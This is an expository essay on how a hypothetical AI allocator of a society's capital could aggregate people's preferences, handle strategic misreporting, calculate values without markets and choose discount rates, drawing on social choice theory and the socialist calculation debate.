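One way around the problem is to rescale everybody's utilities so that each person's worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1, and then count everyone equally. This avoids having to compare how strongly different people feel. But if Alice will die without the hospital and Bob slightly prefers the railway, their preferences count the same, because each has one option at 1 and the other at 0. The result also depends on which other options are included. Adding a waste dump that Bob detests and Alice dislikes about as much as the railway might change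 Bob's scores to 1 for the railway, 0.9 for the hospital and 0 for the dump. The hospital would then beat the railway by 1.9 to 1, although the two tied before the dump was added.

John Nash's bargaining solution doesn't need a common scale for different people's utilities. It selects the option that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without an agreement. For two people, this product is (U₁ − d₁) × (U₂ − d₂), where U is a person's utility from the option and d is their utility without an agreement. Doubling one person's utilities doubles the product for every option, so the same option is still selected.

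The third method weights people by what they already own. Markets do something similar without anyone intending it. Under textbook conditions, a competitive market maximises a weighted sum of utilities in which richer people get larger weights. If everyone's utility is the logarithm of their income, the weights are proportional to wealth.

These rules can give very different results. Suppose Alice's capital would produce 60 on its own and Bob's would produce 20, but an allocator could produce 100 by pooling them. Both have logarithmic utility, so doubling income is worth the same to each of them at any level.

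| Rule | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 50 | 50 |
| Nash bargaining | 70.5 | 29.5 |
| Weights by existing wealth | 75 | 25 |

With equal weights, Alice gets less than the 60 she could have had alone, so she would refuse if she were free to. Critch (2017) stresses in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that several parties will not build an AI together if the terms leave one of them worse off than its best alternative. Equal weights would therefore have to be imposed on Alice, while both people would accept either of the other two rules.

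Voluntary agreement has a drawback too, because Nash bargaining gives more to people who would do better without a deal. If Bob could produce only 5 alone, his share would drop from 29.5 to about 19. In an economy where machines do all the work, people without capital would have almost nothing to fall back on, which is the situation that the proposals for an allocator are meant to address. People would have to bargain before then, or the law would have to set the fallbacks they start from.

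### Arrow's theorem

Another response to the missing scale is to give up on utilities and use only rankings, as elections do. Kenneth Arrow proved that this can't work in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists the conditions that he wanted a procedure for combining rankings to meet:

- It can handle any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
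- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the overall ranking.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- The overall order of any two options depends only on how people order those two. (This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.)

No procedure meets all five conditions when there are at least two people and at least three options. Majority voting fails the second, as an example with three people and three projects shows. The numbers in the table are the people's utilities, which majority voting does not use.

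| | Port | Railway | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Carla | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 19 | 12 |

Alice and Carla prefer the port to the railway, Alice and Bob prefer the railway to the hospital, and Bob and Carla prefer the hospital to the port. Whichever one the allocator builds, two of the three people would prefer a different one.

If the utilities share a common scale, the allocator can add them up and build the railway. Adding utilities relaxes a restriction that comes before the five conditions. Arrow let procedures use only the order of each person's preferences, since he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Of the five conditions, it violates only independence. If Alice valued the railway at 2 instead of 9, its total would fall to 12 and the port would win, although nobody would have changed the order of any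 two projects. Adding utilities still satisfies a weaker kind of independence, because the comparison between the port and the railway depends only on the utilities of those two projects.

Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call richer information about utility the most promising escape from Arrow's theorem. But Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, argues that even when people can compare both levels and differences of utility, the rules still available must ignore a range of questions about distribution. The escape also works only if the comparisons are real, so an allocator with a bad estimate of V would rank options consistently but by the wrong measure.

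### How AI developers already do it

Developers of language models have been combining people's wishes into one objective for years, usually without describing it that way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns a score r(y) for each answer y, so that a random person prefers answer y to answer z with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))). The developers then train the language model to give answers with high scores.

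*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what this method does when people disagree. With complete data and no restriction on the scores, it ranks answers by the Borda rule, an eighteenth-century voting method that scores each option by how often it beats a randomly chosen rival. Borda favours options that few people strongly object to over options that a narrow majority loves. Some developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's verdict, treating the minority as noise. This changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which counts how many rivals an option beats by majority, and so can change which answer wins.

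Adding a near-copy of one option can also change the winner under Borda. Suppose three people prefer a hospital to a railway and two prefer the railway, so the hospital wins. The railway's backers then submit a second, slightly worse railway, which everyone ranks just below the first. With 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, the hospital gets 6 points and the original railway gets 7. Near-copies are common among answers that a language model generates, and they would also be common if an allocator let people propose projects. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to options with many others close to them, but someone still has to define how similar two options must be to count as close.

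A worse failure can occur when the reward model has to judge answers by a limited set of features, as it does in any practical system. One set of parameters must then fit every comparison, and the best overall fit can rank two answers in the wrong order even if everyone agrees on which is better. This result proves that such cases exist but doesn't estimate how common they are. Still, it is a notable flaw, since every standard voting rule respects unanimity.

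Asking each person for only one comparison also hides how much people care. If half the population picks the port and half picks the railway, the answers look the same whether everyone is indifferent or each half regards the other's project as a disaster. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to tell such populations apart under fairly mild assumptions, and that the time people take to answer also carries information. An allocator that collected this information could learn much more about what people want than today's systems do.

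Recent work has moved closer to allocation. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that if people's preferences are linear in an option's features, maximising social welfare becomes a linear optimisation problem, which computers solve routinely. It uses real preferences about who should get donated kidneys and charitable food, among other things, to illustrate the consequences of different objectives. Who should pick the objective is harder to settle than how to compute the result. Some developers train models on a written list of values, called a constitution, and *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) observes that in practice a company board might often decide what goes in it.

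### People who expect different futures

The standard form of Harsanyi's theorem assumes that people agree on the probabilities, but much of the disagreement about investment is over what will happen. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) prove that a fixed weighted sum is not enough when people's beliefs differ.

In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0, whatever its colour. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. An even split gives each 20. But if the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it's red and Bob the whole cake when it's green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot that maximised a fixed weighted sum of their values after seeing the cake couldn't carry out this deal, since the colour doesn't change those values.

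The general result concerns policies that are Pareto optimal by the principals' own lights, meaning that no other policy would look better to one of them without looking worse to another. With two principals, such an agent must at every step choose the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂].

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, P₁(o) is the probability Alice originally gave to everything the agent has observed so far, and E₁[U₁] is her expected utility under her own beliefs, updated on those observations. The terms for Bob work the same way. The agent therefore shifts weight towards whoever predicted events better, in effect settling a bet between them. The theorem does not determine the starting weights. Critch points out that even a policy of serving Alice and ignoring Bob is Pareto optimal.

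Suppose Alice and Bob share 100 units and have logarithmic utility and equal starting weights. Alice thinks a boom in fusion power has a probability of 0.9, and Bob thinks it has a probability of 0.1. If the boom comes, the agent maximises 0.9 × ln(x) + 0.1 × ln(100 − x), where x is Alice's share, so she gets 90. If it doesn't, the weights are swapped and she gets 10.

Beforehand, Alice expects a utility of 0.9 × ln 90 + 0.1 × ln 10, or about 4.28. An even split would give her ln 50, or about 3.91. Bob's calculation is symmetric, so both prefer the deal. Each values the deal as much as a guaranteed 72 units, even though there are only 100 to share.

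They can't both be right. For different true probabilities of the boom, the deal is worth the same as these guaranteed amounts:

| True probability | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 72 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 72 |

The deal creates no wealth and always leaves one person with 90 and the other with 10. Whatever the true probability, they cannot both do better on average than the 50 each would get from an even split. Both want the deal only because at least one of them is wrong about the probability.

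If the boom comes, Bob has 10 and would much rather have 50. He gains nothing by keeping his word, because the uncertainty that made the bet attractive is gone. He may say that he was badly informed, or that his children never agreed to it. Wins also compound, so if Alice wins a second bet at the same odds, the weights become 81 to 1 and she gets almost 99 of the next 100 units. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the advantage depends on the parties honouring the deal after the agent has settled the bets. The losers will try to amend the mandate unless it is fixed, in which case the population is stuck with its old forecasting mistakes.

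The theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. An allocator that forecasts better than anyone could tell Alice and Bob the odds. If both believed it, their beliefs would match, the weights would stop moving and Harsanyi's fixed sum would be correct again. If they didn't, the mandate would have to specify whose beliefs count. Greaves cites an objection to Harsanyi's third premise that applies well here. People may be sovereign over their tastes, but their factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference. That seems right for a population's savings, at least for pure bets like this one, which can't benefit both sides whatever the truth is. But the allocator would then be refusing a deal that all its principals want.

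### The incentive to exaggerate

So far we have assumed that the allocator knows what people want. It would have to find out, and people who know that their answers affect the result have a reason to misstate their wishes. Suppose three people want 20, 40 and 60 percent of a budget to go to research, and the allocator uses the average of their answers. If they all answer truthfully, research gets 40 percent. If the person who wants 60 asks for 100 instead, research gets about 53 percent, which is closer to what they want.

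Using the median answer would stop this exaggeration, because a person who wants 60 but asks for 100 leaves the median at 40. But this depends on people having one favourite point on a line and liking options less the further they are from it. If people can have any preferences and at least three outcomes are possible, then by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem the only deterministic rule under which honesty is always everyone's best strategy is a dictatorship. Choosing partly at random doesn't help much, because the only rules that keep honesty the best strategy are then lotteries over rules that either let one person choose or allow only two outcomes.

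*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) applies this to AI. In an assistance game, a robot tries to serve a person whose goals it doesn't know, and learns them by watching what the person does. A single person benefits from teaching the robot well, but when the robot maximises the sum of several people's payoffs, each may gain by misleading it. The paper tests this on a small grid where two people demonstrate routes and the robot infers a single goal from both. The second person did best by demonstrating honestly when the two people's goals were similar, and by exaggerating the difference when the goals conflicted.

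The proposed remedy is to make people give something up when they lie. If people get real benefits from their own demonstrations, someone who pretends to love the railway has to spend time and money on trains. A follow-up paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), calls such an arrangement "collegial". When the direct consequences of people's choices matter enough compared with the robot's later actions, honesty becomes the best strategy under any rule. Smaller direct consequences also help. In a vote among three people over three options, the share of possible preferences that give someone a reason to lie falls from a third to a ninth when a person's own choice matters as much to them as the robot's.

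This result suits an assistant with a limited role better than an agent that allocates everyone's wealth. It depends on people securing a large part of their rewards through their own actions, and an agent that invests all the capital and hands out all the income leaves them few actions that matter. The more the agent takes over, the less it can trust what people tell it. Even from honest behaviour, it learns mainly what people like best and little about how they would rank the rest.

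Another remedy, from economics, is to charge each person for the losses their reported wishes impose on others. These payments can make honest reporting each person's best choice, but they measure wishes in money, and a rich person will pay more than a poor one for the same benefit. An allocator that used them would need to correct for wealth, which brings back the problem of finding a common scale.

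Lying may also get easier. People with their own AI advisers could work out in seconds which exaggeration would benefit them most, and the follow-up paper shows that this calculation is quick for one common learning method. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats strategic behaviour in feedback as one of five themes in aligning AI with many people. However, an allocator with years of data on how people live might catch many lies, though people who dislike being watched may reasonably object.

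### Who counts as a principal

All of these results, including Arrow's and Harsanyi's, assume a fixed list of people. Anyone not on the list has a weight of zero, and the Pareto principle doesn't protect them. A dam that benefits every citizen but floods a valley across the border satisfies the principle, because the people in the valley aren't principals. They could bargain through an allocator of their own, if their country had one strong enough to influence the decision.

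Most people would include children among those whose wishes count, but a two-year-old can't rank investment plans or threaten to leave a negotiation. Someone else has to report the child's wishes, and parents or officials may have interests of their own. The allocator might be a better guardian than either, but then it would be supplying wishes that are supposed to direct it.

Accounting for future people's wishes is even harder, because the allocator's decisions affect how many people there will be. With a fixed population, maximising total utility and maximising average utility lead to the same choice, as Harsanyi notes. Suppose instead that one plan leads to 100 people with a utility of 10 each, and another leads to 150 people with 8 each. The second plan has the higher total utility, 1,200 compared with 1,000, but the first has the higher average. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine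 which plan is better, and neither can a vote, since some of the voters would exist under only one of the plans.

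## Finding out where capital is worth most

Even with an agreed objective and list of principals, the allocator would not know whether a tonne of steel does more good in a bridge, a tractor or a hospital. Investors today mostly settle such questions with prices. A builder who finds steel expensive may switch to concrete without learning who else wants the steel. If one agent holds all the capital, nobody buys or sells steel, so it has no market price. Economists have argued for a century, in the socialist calculation debate, over whether a planner can manage without such prices.

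### The socialist calculation debate

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), a reply to Otto Neurath, who had argued that central planning was feasible. Mises accepted that people can judge what consumer goods are worth to them and, under simple conditions, what tools and materials are worth too. But in an industrial economy steel has thousands of uses, and comparing them takes a common unit, which market prices provide. A firm that can't make a profit at the going prices learns that other firms have better uses for its inputs. If the state owns every steel mill and factory, steel moves between departments without ever getting a price. Prices left over from capitalism would help for a while, but in a later passage on Econlib, Mises questioned what use the prices of 1900 would be to a director in 1949.

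In the 1930s, the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner proposed a way to have prices without private owners. A planning board would announce a price for every capital good, and the first prices could be arbitrary. Managers of state firms would take these prices as given and look for the cheapest way to produce. If the managers asked for more steel than there was, the board would raise the price of steel, and if steel piled up, lower it. After enough rounds, supply would match demand. Households would still buy consumer goods and choose jobs in ordinary markets. Parson (2020) recounts in *Max* that critics on the left found this hybrid not socialist enough, while critics on the right objected that Lange had ignored the incentives of managers and entrepreneurs.

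Friedrich Hayek replied, most famously in a 1945 essay, that much of the knowledge needed to use resources well is local and short-lived. A shipper knows which truck will leave half empty tomorrow, and a farmer knows that one corner of a field drains badly (an example from Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*). Statistics leave out such facts, so Hayek concluded that a planner must somehow leave the decisions that depend on them to the "man on the spot" (quoted in Econlib, 2010). Prices let these people coordinate their decisions. If a copper mine floods, the price of copper rises, and plumbers use less of it without hearing about the flood.

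Some of this knowledge is also tacit, meaning that the people who have it can't put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Cyclists, for example, stay upright without being able to explain how.

Lange returned to the debate in an essay published posthumously in 1967, arguing that a computer could solve the economy's equations in less than a second and that the market was just a "computing device of the pre-electronic age". Lange still saw some use for markets because some problems might be too large or too costly for any computer. But Lange thought them a poor guide to long-term investment, because today's prices reflect today's conditions and a large investment changes those conditions. For example, people began to want television sets only after someone had created a television industry. This is a serious point for an allocator, whose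 power stations and railways would last for decades.

Chile made the best-known attempt to use computers to manage a national economy. In the early 1970s, its socialist government brought in the British cybernetician Stafford Beer to design Cybersyn. Factories would send production data to a central network, and planners would watch the economy from a room full of screens, as QOSHE's *Could Artificial Intelligence Finally Make Central Planning Work?* (2026) describes. Engineers linked factories by telex and built a prototype of the room, but nobody ran the economy from it, and the coup of 1973 ended the project. Cybersyn therefore tested neither Lange's claim nor Hayek's.

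### A plan with two products

A small example shows what a computer can and can't do for a planner. Suppose an allocator has 100 tonnes of steel and 80 weeks of skilled labour. A water pump takes 2 tonnes and 1 week, and a heater takes 1 tonne and 1 week. The allocator believes that a pump is worth 3 and a heater 2. If it makes x pumps and y heaters, its problem is to

maximise 3x + 2y, subject to 2x + y ≤ 100 and x + y ≤ 80.

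The best plan is to make 20 pumps and 60 heaters, which uses all the steel and labour and is worth 180. Making only pumps would be worth 150, and making only heaters 160.

The solution also gives each resource a shadow price, which is how much the objective would rise if one more unit were available. With 101 tonnes of steel, the allocator could make 21 pumps and 59 heaters, worth 181, so the shadow price of steel is 1. An extra week of labour would allow 19 pumps and 62 heaters, also worth 181, so the shadow price of labour is 1. The allocator therefore knows what a tonne of steel is worth without anyone having traded it, which is a real answer to Mises. Computers now solve problems of this type with enormous numbers of products.

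But the answer depends on the values 3 and 2 being right. Suppose the wells in the region are drying up, the villagers know it, and a pump is actually worth 4.5. The best plan is then 50 pumps and no heaters, worth 225. The old plan yields 210 at the true values, so the allocator loses 15, and a faster computer would not prevent the loss because the error is in the values it was given.

The shadow prices are wrong too. At the true values, an extra tonne of steel is worth 2.25 and an extra week of labour is worth nothing, because the best plan leaves 30 weeks unused. An allocator that trusted its own price of 1 for a week of labour might train more workers. With one more week of labour, it would make one fewer pump and two more heaters, and the true value of its output would fall by half a unit.

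Small errors can be harmless, though. For any pump value between 2 and 4, the original plan is still best, so an allocator that was off by 0.9 would lose nothing. How much Hayek's argument matters in practice therefore depends on how large a planner's errors are and on whether they fall near a point where the best plan changes.

In a market, the steel mills wouldn't need to know about the wells. If steel and labour each cost 1 per unit, a pump costs 3 to make and a heater costs 2. Villagers will pay 4.5 for a pump, while a heater sells for 2, so pump makers expand and bid up the price of steel until heaters are no longer worth making. Lange's board could reach the same result, since pump factory managers would ask for more steel and the board would raise its price. Both methods work because someone close to the villagers acts on local knowledge. Hayek doubted that a planner could ever gather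 such knowledge centrally, but AI might make that possible.

### What AI could move to the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that it will. Their chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, models a firm rather than a country, to work out who should own the firm's assets. Suppose a headquarters and two local managers run a chain of two cafés. Each can put effort into something that no contract can specify in advance, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Afterwards they divide the income by the Shapley value, which pays each of them the average of what they would add to the group over all the orders in which the members could join. A manager who owns the ovens could earn something even if the bargaining failed, so owning them gives the manager a larger share and more reason to make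 the effort.

Two numbers matter most. The first, λ, is how many times more a manager's effort adds when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of one. The second, α, is the fraction of the effort's value that the manager could get without headquarters. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, the manager's reward for extra effort is proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns everything, and to 1/6 + α/2 if the managers own their cafés. The first is larger when

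λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has more reason to make an effort when it owns everything, so this condition is enough for central ownership to produce more. If managers could get a fifth of the value on their own, coordination would have to raise the return on effort by 60 percent to meet it. Central ownership can also produce more with smaller gains if headquarters' effort matters a great deal.

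Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's assumption that each café is worthless without local knowledge, which its manager can't pass on to anyone else. Owning the second café then gives headquarters no advantage in working with the first manager, because the second café is useless without its own manager. Headquarters therefore makes the same effort whoever owns the ovens, but the managers work harder if they own them. As a result, local ownership always produces more, however large the potential gains from coordination.

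They think AI undermines the assumption in three ways. It makes recorded knowledge easier to find and use, for instance by reading old archives. It extracts skills that people can't explain, by learning from transcripts of expert workers or from the sensors of driverless cars. It also finds patterns that no person could have listed, such as signs of fraud in millions of payments. A shopkeeper once knew better than a distant executive which customers liked peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's sales data can now give the executive the advantage. Once headquarters can own the knowledge along with the ovens, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

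The other obstacle is attention. If there are N cafés and headquarters can keep track of only K of them, the condition for central ownership becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés, α at 0.2 and a headquarters that can follow ten of them, coordination would have to make effort about 12 times as productive. If AI lets the headquarters follow all 100, a factor of about 1.2 is enough.

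Brynjolfsson and Hitzig conclude that AI able to do all human mental work would centralise far more decisions, though not all. People on the spot would keep an advantage in rare situations that have left little data, and local machines would keep one where a signal to the centre takes too long. Laws or customs may also reserve some decisions for people. AI can also decentralise decisions by giving the cafés the knowledge that headquarters holds. But where the cafés depend heavily on one another, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect central decision-making to prevail.

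Their evidence comes mostly from shops. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to its head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each one would stock. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 percent of sales in the 1970s and have over 40 percent today. These trends support the prediction only weakly, because they began long before modern AI and were also driven by mergers and private equity. Walmart also plans what its stores stock but buys trucks, land and ice cream at prices that other firms help to set. An allocator that owned all the capital would have no such prices to use, unless it used another country's.

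### Knowledge that nobody has yet

In the café model, the manager already knows what the neighbourhood likes, and the only question is whether the manager can pass that knowledge on. Critics of AI planning think the more important knowledge doesn't exist until somebody tries something. Boettke and Candela, in *Problem with Technosocialism*, accuse supporters of AI planning of repeating Lange's mistake of treating the economy as a calculation. In a passage quoted by the blog Conversable Economist, they add that positing a planner with perfect knowledge of an unchanging economy assumes the problem is already solved. Such an economy would also have no growth, because nobody would have anything left to discover. They describe the market as "a social learning process".

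The AI company Thinking Machines agrees. In a statement reported in July 2026 and reposted by the blogger DBx (2026), it wrote that planning fails because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately", and that a centralised intelligence would have the same problem.

The favourite examples are new products. Akio Morita launched the Sony Walkman in 1979 over the objections of the rest of the company, after Sony's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Cosmos Institute argues that no amount of data on what consumers said they wanted would have produced the Walkman, because people came to want it partly because it existed. That may be true of surveys, but Morita got the idea from seeing people carry large stereos to the beach and play music in their cars, which an AI could also have observed. The stronger part of the example is that Morita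 couldn't know the Walkman would sell until it was in the shops. An allocator would also have to make things and see whether people wanted them.

Cosmos Institute also retells a story by the economist Israel Kirzner. A mother pays a salesman five dollars for a toy that calms her teething child, then sees that it is only a plastic container of marbles. She had marbles and a container in the kitchen but had never thought of combining them. Kirzner's point is that having information is different from being alert to what one could do with it, and Cosmos Institute thinks this alertness is hard to program. The story seems a poor illustration of that claim, because AI is increasingly good at searching through combinations of known things for a useful one. Even *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), a column by the Dutch pension manager APG that rejects AI planning, notes that AI is solving mathematical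 problems that had defeated researchers for decades.

Martinelli, in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, goes further and argues that AI planning is impossible in principle. A chess program is "reactive" because it finds its own way to a goal that someone else set. Entrepreneurs are "proactive" because they create new goals, which Martinelli thinks only individual human beings can do. Governments and AI systems get their goals from their members, developers, data or users. A planned economy would therefore lack the entrepreneurs who drive a market.

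The distinction is less sharp than the argument requires. Martinelli writes that entrepreneurs have one general aim, profit, and invent more specific goals in pursuit of it, such as making a remote control for washing machines. An AI told to make people better off could invent specific goals in the same way. Martinelli replies in a footnote that artificial general intelligence is not foreseeable and is probably impossible. The argument then depends on the assumption that no such allocator will exist, so it is of little use to people who expect one.

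### Watching, simulating and trading

Supporters of an allocator could reply that it would observe far more than any ministry. Cosmos Institute's hardest case for them is a bank manager who senses in a meeting that something is wrong with a borrower. The manager takes in posture, rhythm of speech and differences from earlier meetings all at once, and couldn't list the clues. A model might learn to spot them from recordings of thousands of such meetings. Cosmos Institute objects that somebody must first decide what to record, and that this decision already involves the judgement the model is supposed to replace. That may well be true, but the model could still predict at least as well as the manager. A bank could test this by having both rate the same loans and comparing the ratings with who repays. Computers can now drive cars, which Polanyi once gave as an example of a skill that no schooling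 in theory could replace.

Incentives and freedom of choice set a firmer limit on what an allocator could observe. Parson imagines an AI planner called Max with unlimited computing power, and finds that it would still be limited most by its data. Shoppers' choices reveal what they want only while they are free to choose and have limited money to spend. Partly for this reason, Parson lets people go on buying what they like. So did Lange, and so do Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, who designed a computerised socialism in which workers spend certificates for the hours they have worked. An allocator that followed them would still have prices for bread and shoes, but it would have to use those prices to work out the value of steel, machines and untested ideas.

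The agent might try to find out by simulation. Martinelli describes how an AI could replay a model of the economy hundreds of times per second, correcting shortages and surpluses until it found a workable plan. This would spare people the shortages that Lange's trial and error would cause. But a simulation can only work out the consequences of what is put into it. If the simulated villagers value a pump at 3, a thousand years of simulated trading will still end with 20 pumps, even if the real villagers value pumps differently.

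The allocator could instead run real experiments in which its copies manage separate budgets and bid against each other for steel. Their bids would carry information if the copies knew different things, for example because each worked in a different town. The copies would be less useful for judging new ideas, because they run the same model and may all make the same mistake. If 20 independent investors each have a 10 percent chance of seeing the merit in a strange idea, the chance that at least one will fund it is about 88 percent, but if all 20 think alike, it is only 10 percent. Morita needed only one company to take the risk. An allocator could set aside money for projects it expects to fail, but APG asks who would decide which ideas get tested and which failures deserve a second chance.

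Parson compares three ways for Max to run an economy that still has firms. Max could tell each firm how much to use and produce, but human managers would then cut quality and hide what they know, however good the computer was. Max could instead set all prices, which would give managers a reason to be efficient but would require Max to calculate what a market would have revealed anyway. Parson prefers a third version, in which buyers and sellers agree on prices and Max adds a tax or subsidy to each transaction for its effects on other people, so coal would cost more and education would cost less. This version keeps markets where they work and uses AI where they are known to fail. It also gives Max a much smaller job than investing all the capital.

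Parson's worry about dishonest managers would largely disappear if every manager were a copy of the allocator and all the copies kept to the mandate. The case for full planning is therefore much stronger in an economy without human managers.

### Whether abundance excuses waste

Guthmann's defence of ASI socialism avoids most of this debate by conceding that planning may be less efficient than capitalism. Guthmann argues that even if a single planner were only 1 percent as efficient as capitalism after superintelligence, it would produce more than enough for everyone to live very well. Whether that is true depends on how much the economy grows. Guthmann speaks of people becoming a million times wealthier, and 1 percent of that is ten thousand times today's wealth. With hundredfold growth, however, the planned economy would only match today's, and with fiftyfold growth people would be half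 as rich as they are now.

An average of 1 percent could also hide fatal gaps. A planner that made a thousand times too many pumps and no insulin could have a high total output, but people with diabetes would die. Guthmann's argument works only if the planner reliably produces the essentials, even if it wastes a lot. That is plausible for food and housing, since needs for these are fairly predictable, but less so for treatments that nobody has invented yet.

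More production also does little to relieve the scarcity of goods whose supply can't grow. Parson expects scarcity to persist even with perfect technology, partly because many things people want are signs of status, and only a few people can have the highest status. Guthmann asks who would get to live in New York City and trusts the superintelligence to find a relatively fair answer. A much richer population would still have only one Manhattan, so the allocator would still need prices, queues or lotteries to ration such goods.

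Waste would also matter more if other countries avoided it. A country with 1 percent of its neighbour's output per person might be very comfortable by today's standards and still be unable to defend itself. The argument that abundance excuses inefficiency is therefore strongest where one allocator serves the whole world or where rivals pose no threat. It is a good argument in those cases, because most people would accept some waste in return for a secure and comfortable life.

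### An economy full of AI agents

AI would also change the economy that the allocator has to plan. Robson and Tosi argue in *AI and Political Economy* that the task is impossible because a planning AI would have to model all the other AIs that buy, sell and invest, including how each of them models the rest. They also claim that it would have to track the relevant thoughts of everyone in the world economy in real time. That requirement is too strong, since Walmart stocks its shelves quite well without knowing what its customers are thinking. But their point about other AIs is harder to dismiss. By the time a planner could run today's economy, the same technology might have transformed that economy with new products and faster traders.

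Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call this a "red queen" scenario, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Their condition for central ownership contains N/K, the number of things to coordinate divided by the number that the centre can follow. If AI makes both a thousand times larger, the ratio stays the same and the centre gains nothing from its greater capacity. Nobody knows which would grow faster. But a centre can also make coordination simpler. If 1,000 agents all deal directly with one another, each has 999 links to keep track of, for a total of 999,000. If they deal only with a hub, each has one, for a total of 1,000.

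An allocator that ran the whole economy through copies of itself could ask them their plans instead of guessing. Independent AIs might agree to follow rules that make them easier to predict, if they all gained from it. But a national allocator couldn't absorb the AIs of other countries, and would have to trade with them without knowing their plans. That trade would give it prices for capital goods set by separate owners, which Mises thought a socialist planner must lack.

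## Choosing between spending now and investing for later

Interest rates now help determine how much a population saves. When people want to borrow more than others want to lend, rates rise, and some people borrow less or lend more. An allocator that owned all the capital would have no interest rate to rely on, so it would have to decide directly how much of this year's output people consume and how much goes into factories, power lines and research, whose benefits come later.

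### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually start from a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg.

Here r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a future benefit is marked down against a present one. It is also the return an investment must earn to be worth the consumption people give up for it. The growth rate of consumption per person is g. How fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer is measured by η. If they consume 1 percent more, one further unit is worth about η percent less to them. The rate of pure time preference, δ, is the amount by which well-being counts for less with each year of delay, however rich people are.

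Suppose δ is 1 percent, η is 1.5 and consumption grows by 2 percent a year. People next year will be 2 percent richer, so an extra unit will be worth 3 percent less to them, and the delay takes off another 1 percent. An investment must therefore return 4 percent. If consumption grows by 20 percent instead, the required return is 31 percent. A benefit of 1,000 in ten years is worth 676 today at the lower rate and 67 at the higher one, mostly because the recipients will be about six times richer than people are now.

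An allocator should still invest during an AI boom, because an economy growing at 20 percent a year probably has many projects that return more than the required 31 percent. The growth rate g depends partly on the allocator's own decisions, since investing more raises growth. Faster growth in turn raises the required return, until the best remaining project only just meets it.

The simple rule also leaves out uncertainty. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives a version that subtracts ½η² times the variance of growth, because extra savings are most valuable if growth turns out to be low. If 20 percent growth is only an average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the required return on a safe investment falls from 31 to 26.5 percent. With a standard deviation of 40 points, it falls to 13 percent. Fast growth also stops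 being a reason to save less if AI keeps inventing things that people want as badly as what they already have, because extra consumption then stays valuable.

Economists who accept the same basic theory can therefore make opposite predictions. Chow and colleagues expect the approach of very powerful AI to push interest rates up sharply. In a model by Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero.

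### Which terms are facts

How fast the economy will grow is a factual question, although nobody knows the answer in advance. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes scenarios of modest, substantial and extreme change by 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. An agent that forecasts better could narrow this range.

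The agent could not find δ or η in the same way. Part of δ can be factual: the chance that nobody will be left to enjoy a distant benefit, which the agent could estimate. The rest is an ethical judgement about whether later well-being matters less. With δ at 1 percent, the well-being of someone living a century from now counts for 37 percent as much as that of someone alive today. How people save and insure themselves gives some evidence about η, but using η to compare a richer generation with a poorer one means judging how much inequality matters.

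Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, asked philosophers and economists for these numbers. Both groups recommended an average discount rate of 2.27 percent, but the median philosopher put δ at 0.075 percent and η at 1.25, while the median economist chose 0.5 percent and 1. One philosopher wrote that time has no moral significance in itself, and another wrote that people may give more weight to those nearer and dearer to them. Only 10 to 15 philosophers gave numbers, so their medians are rough.

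The agreement also depends on slow growth. At 2 percent growth, the philosophers' medians give a rate of about 2.6 percent and the economists' give 2.5 percent. At 20 percent growth, the rates are 25.1 and 20.5 percent. So a disagreement that hardly affects climate policy today could shift a large part of national income between consumption and investment in an economy transformed by AI.

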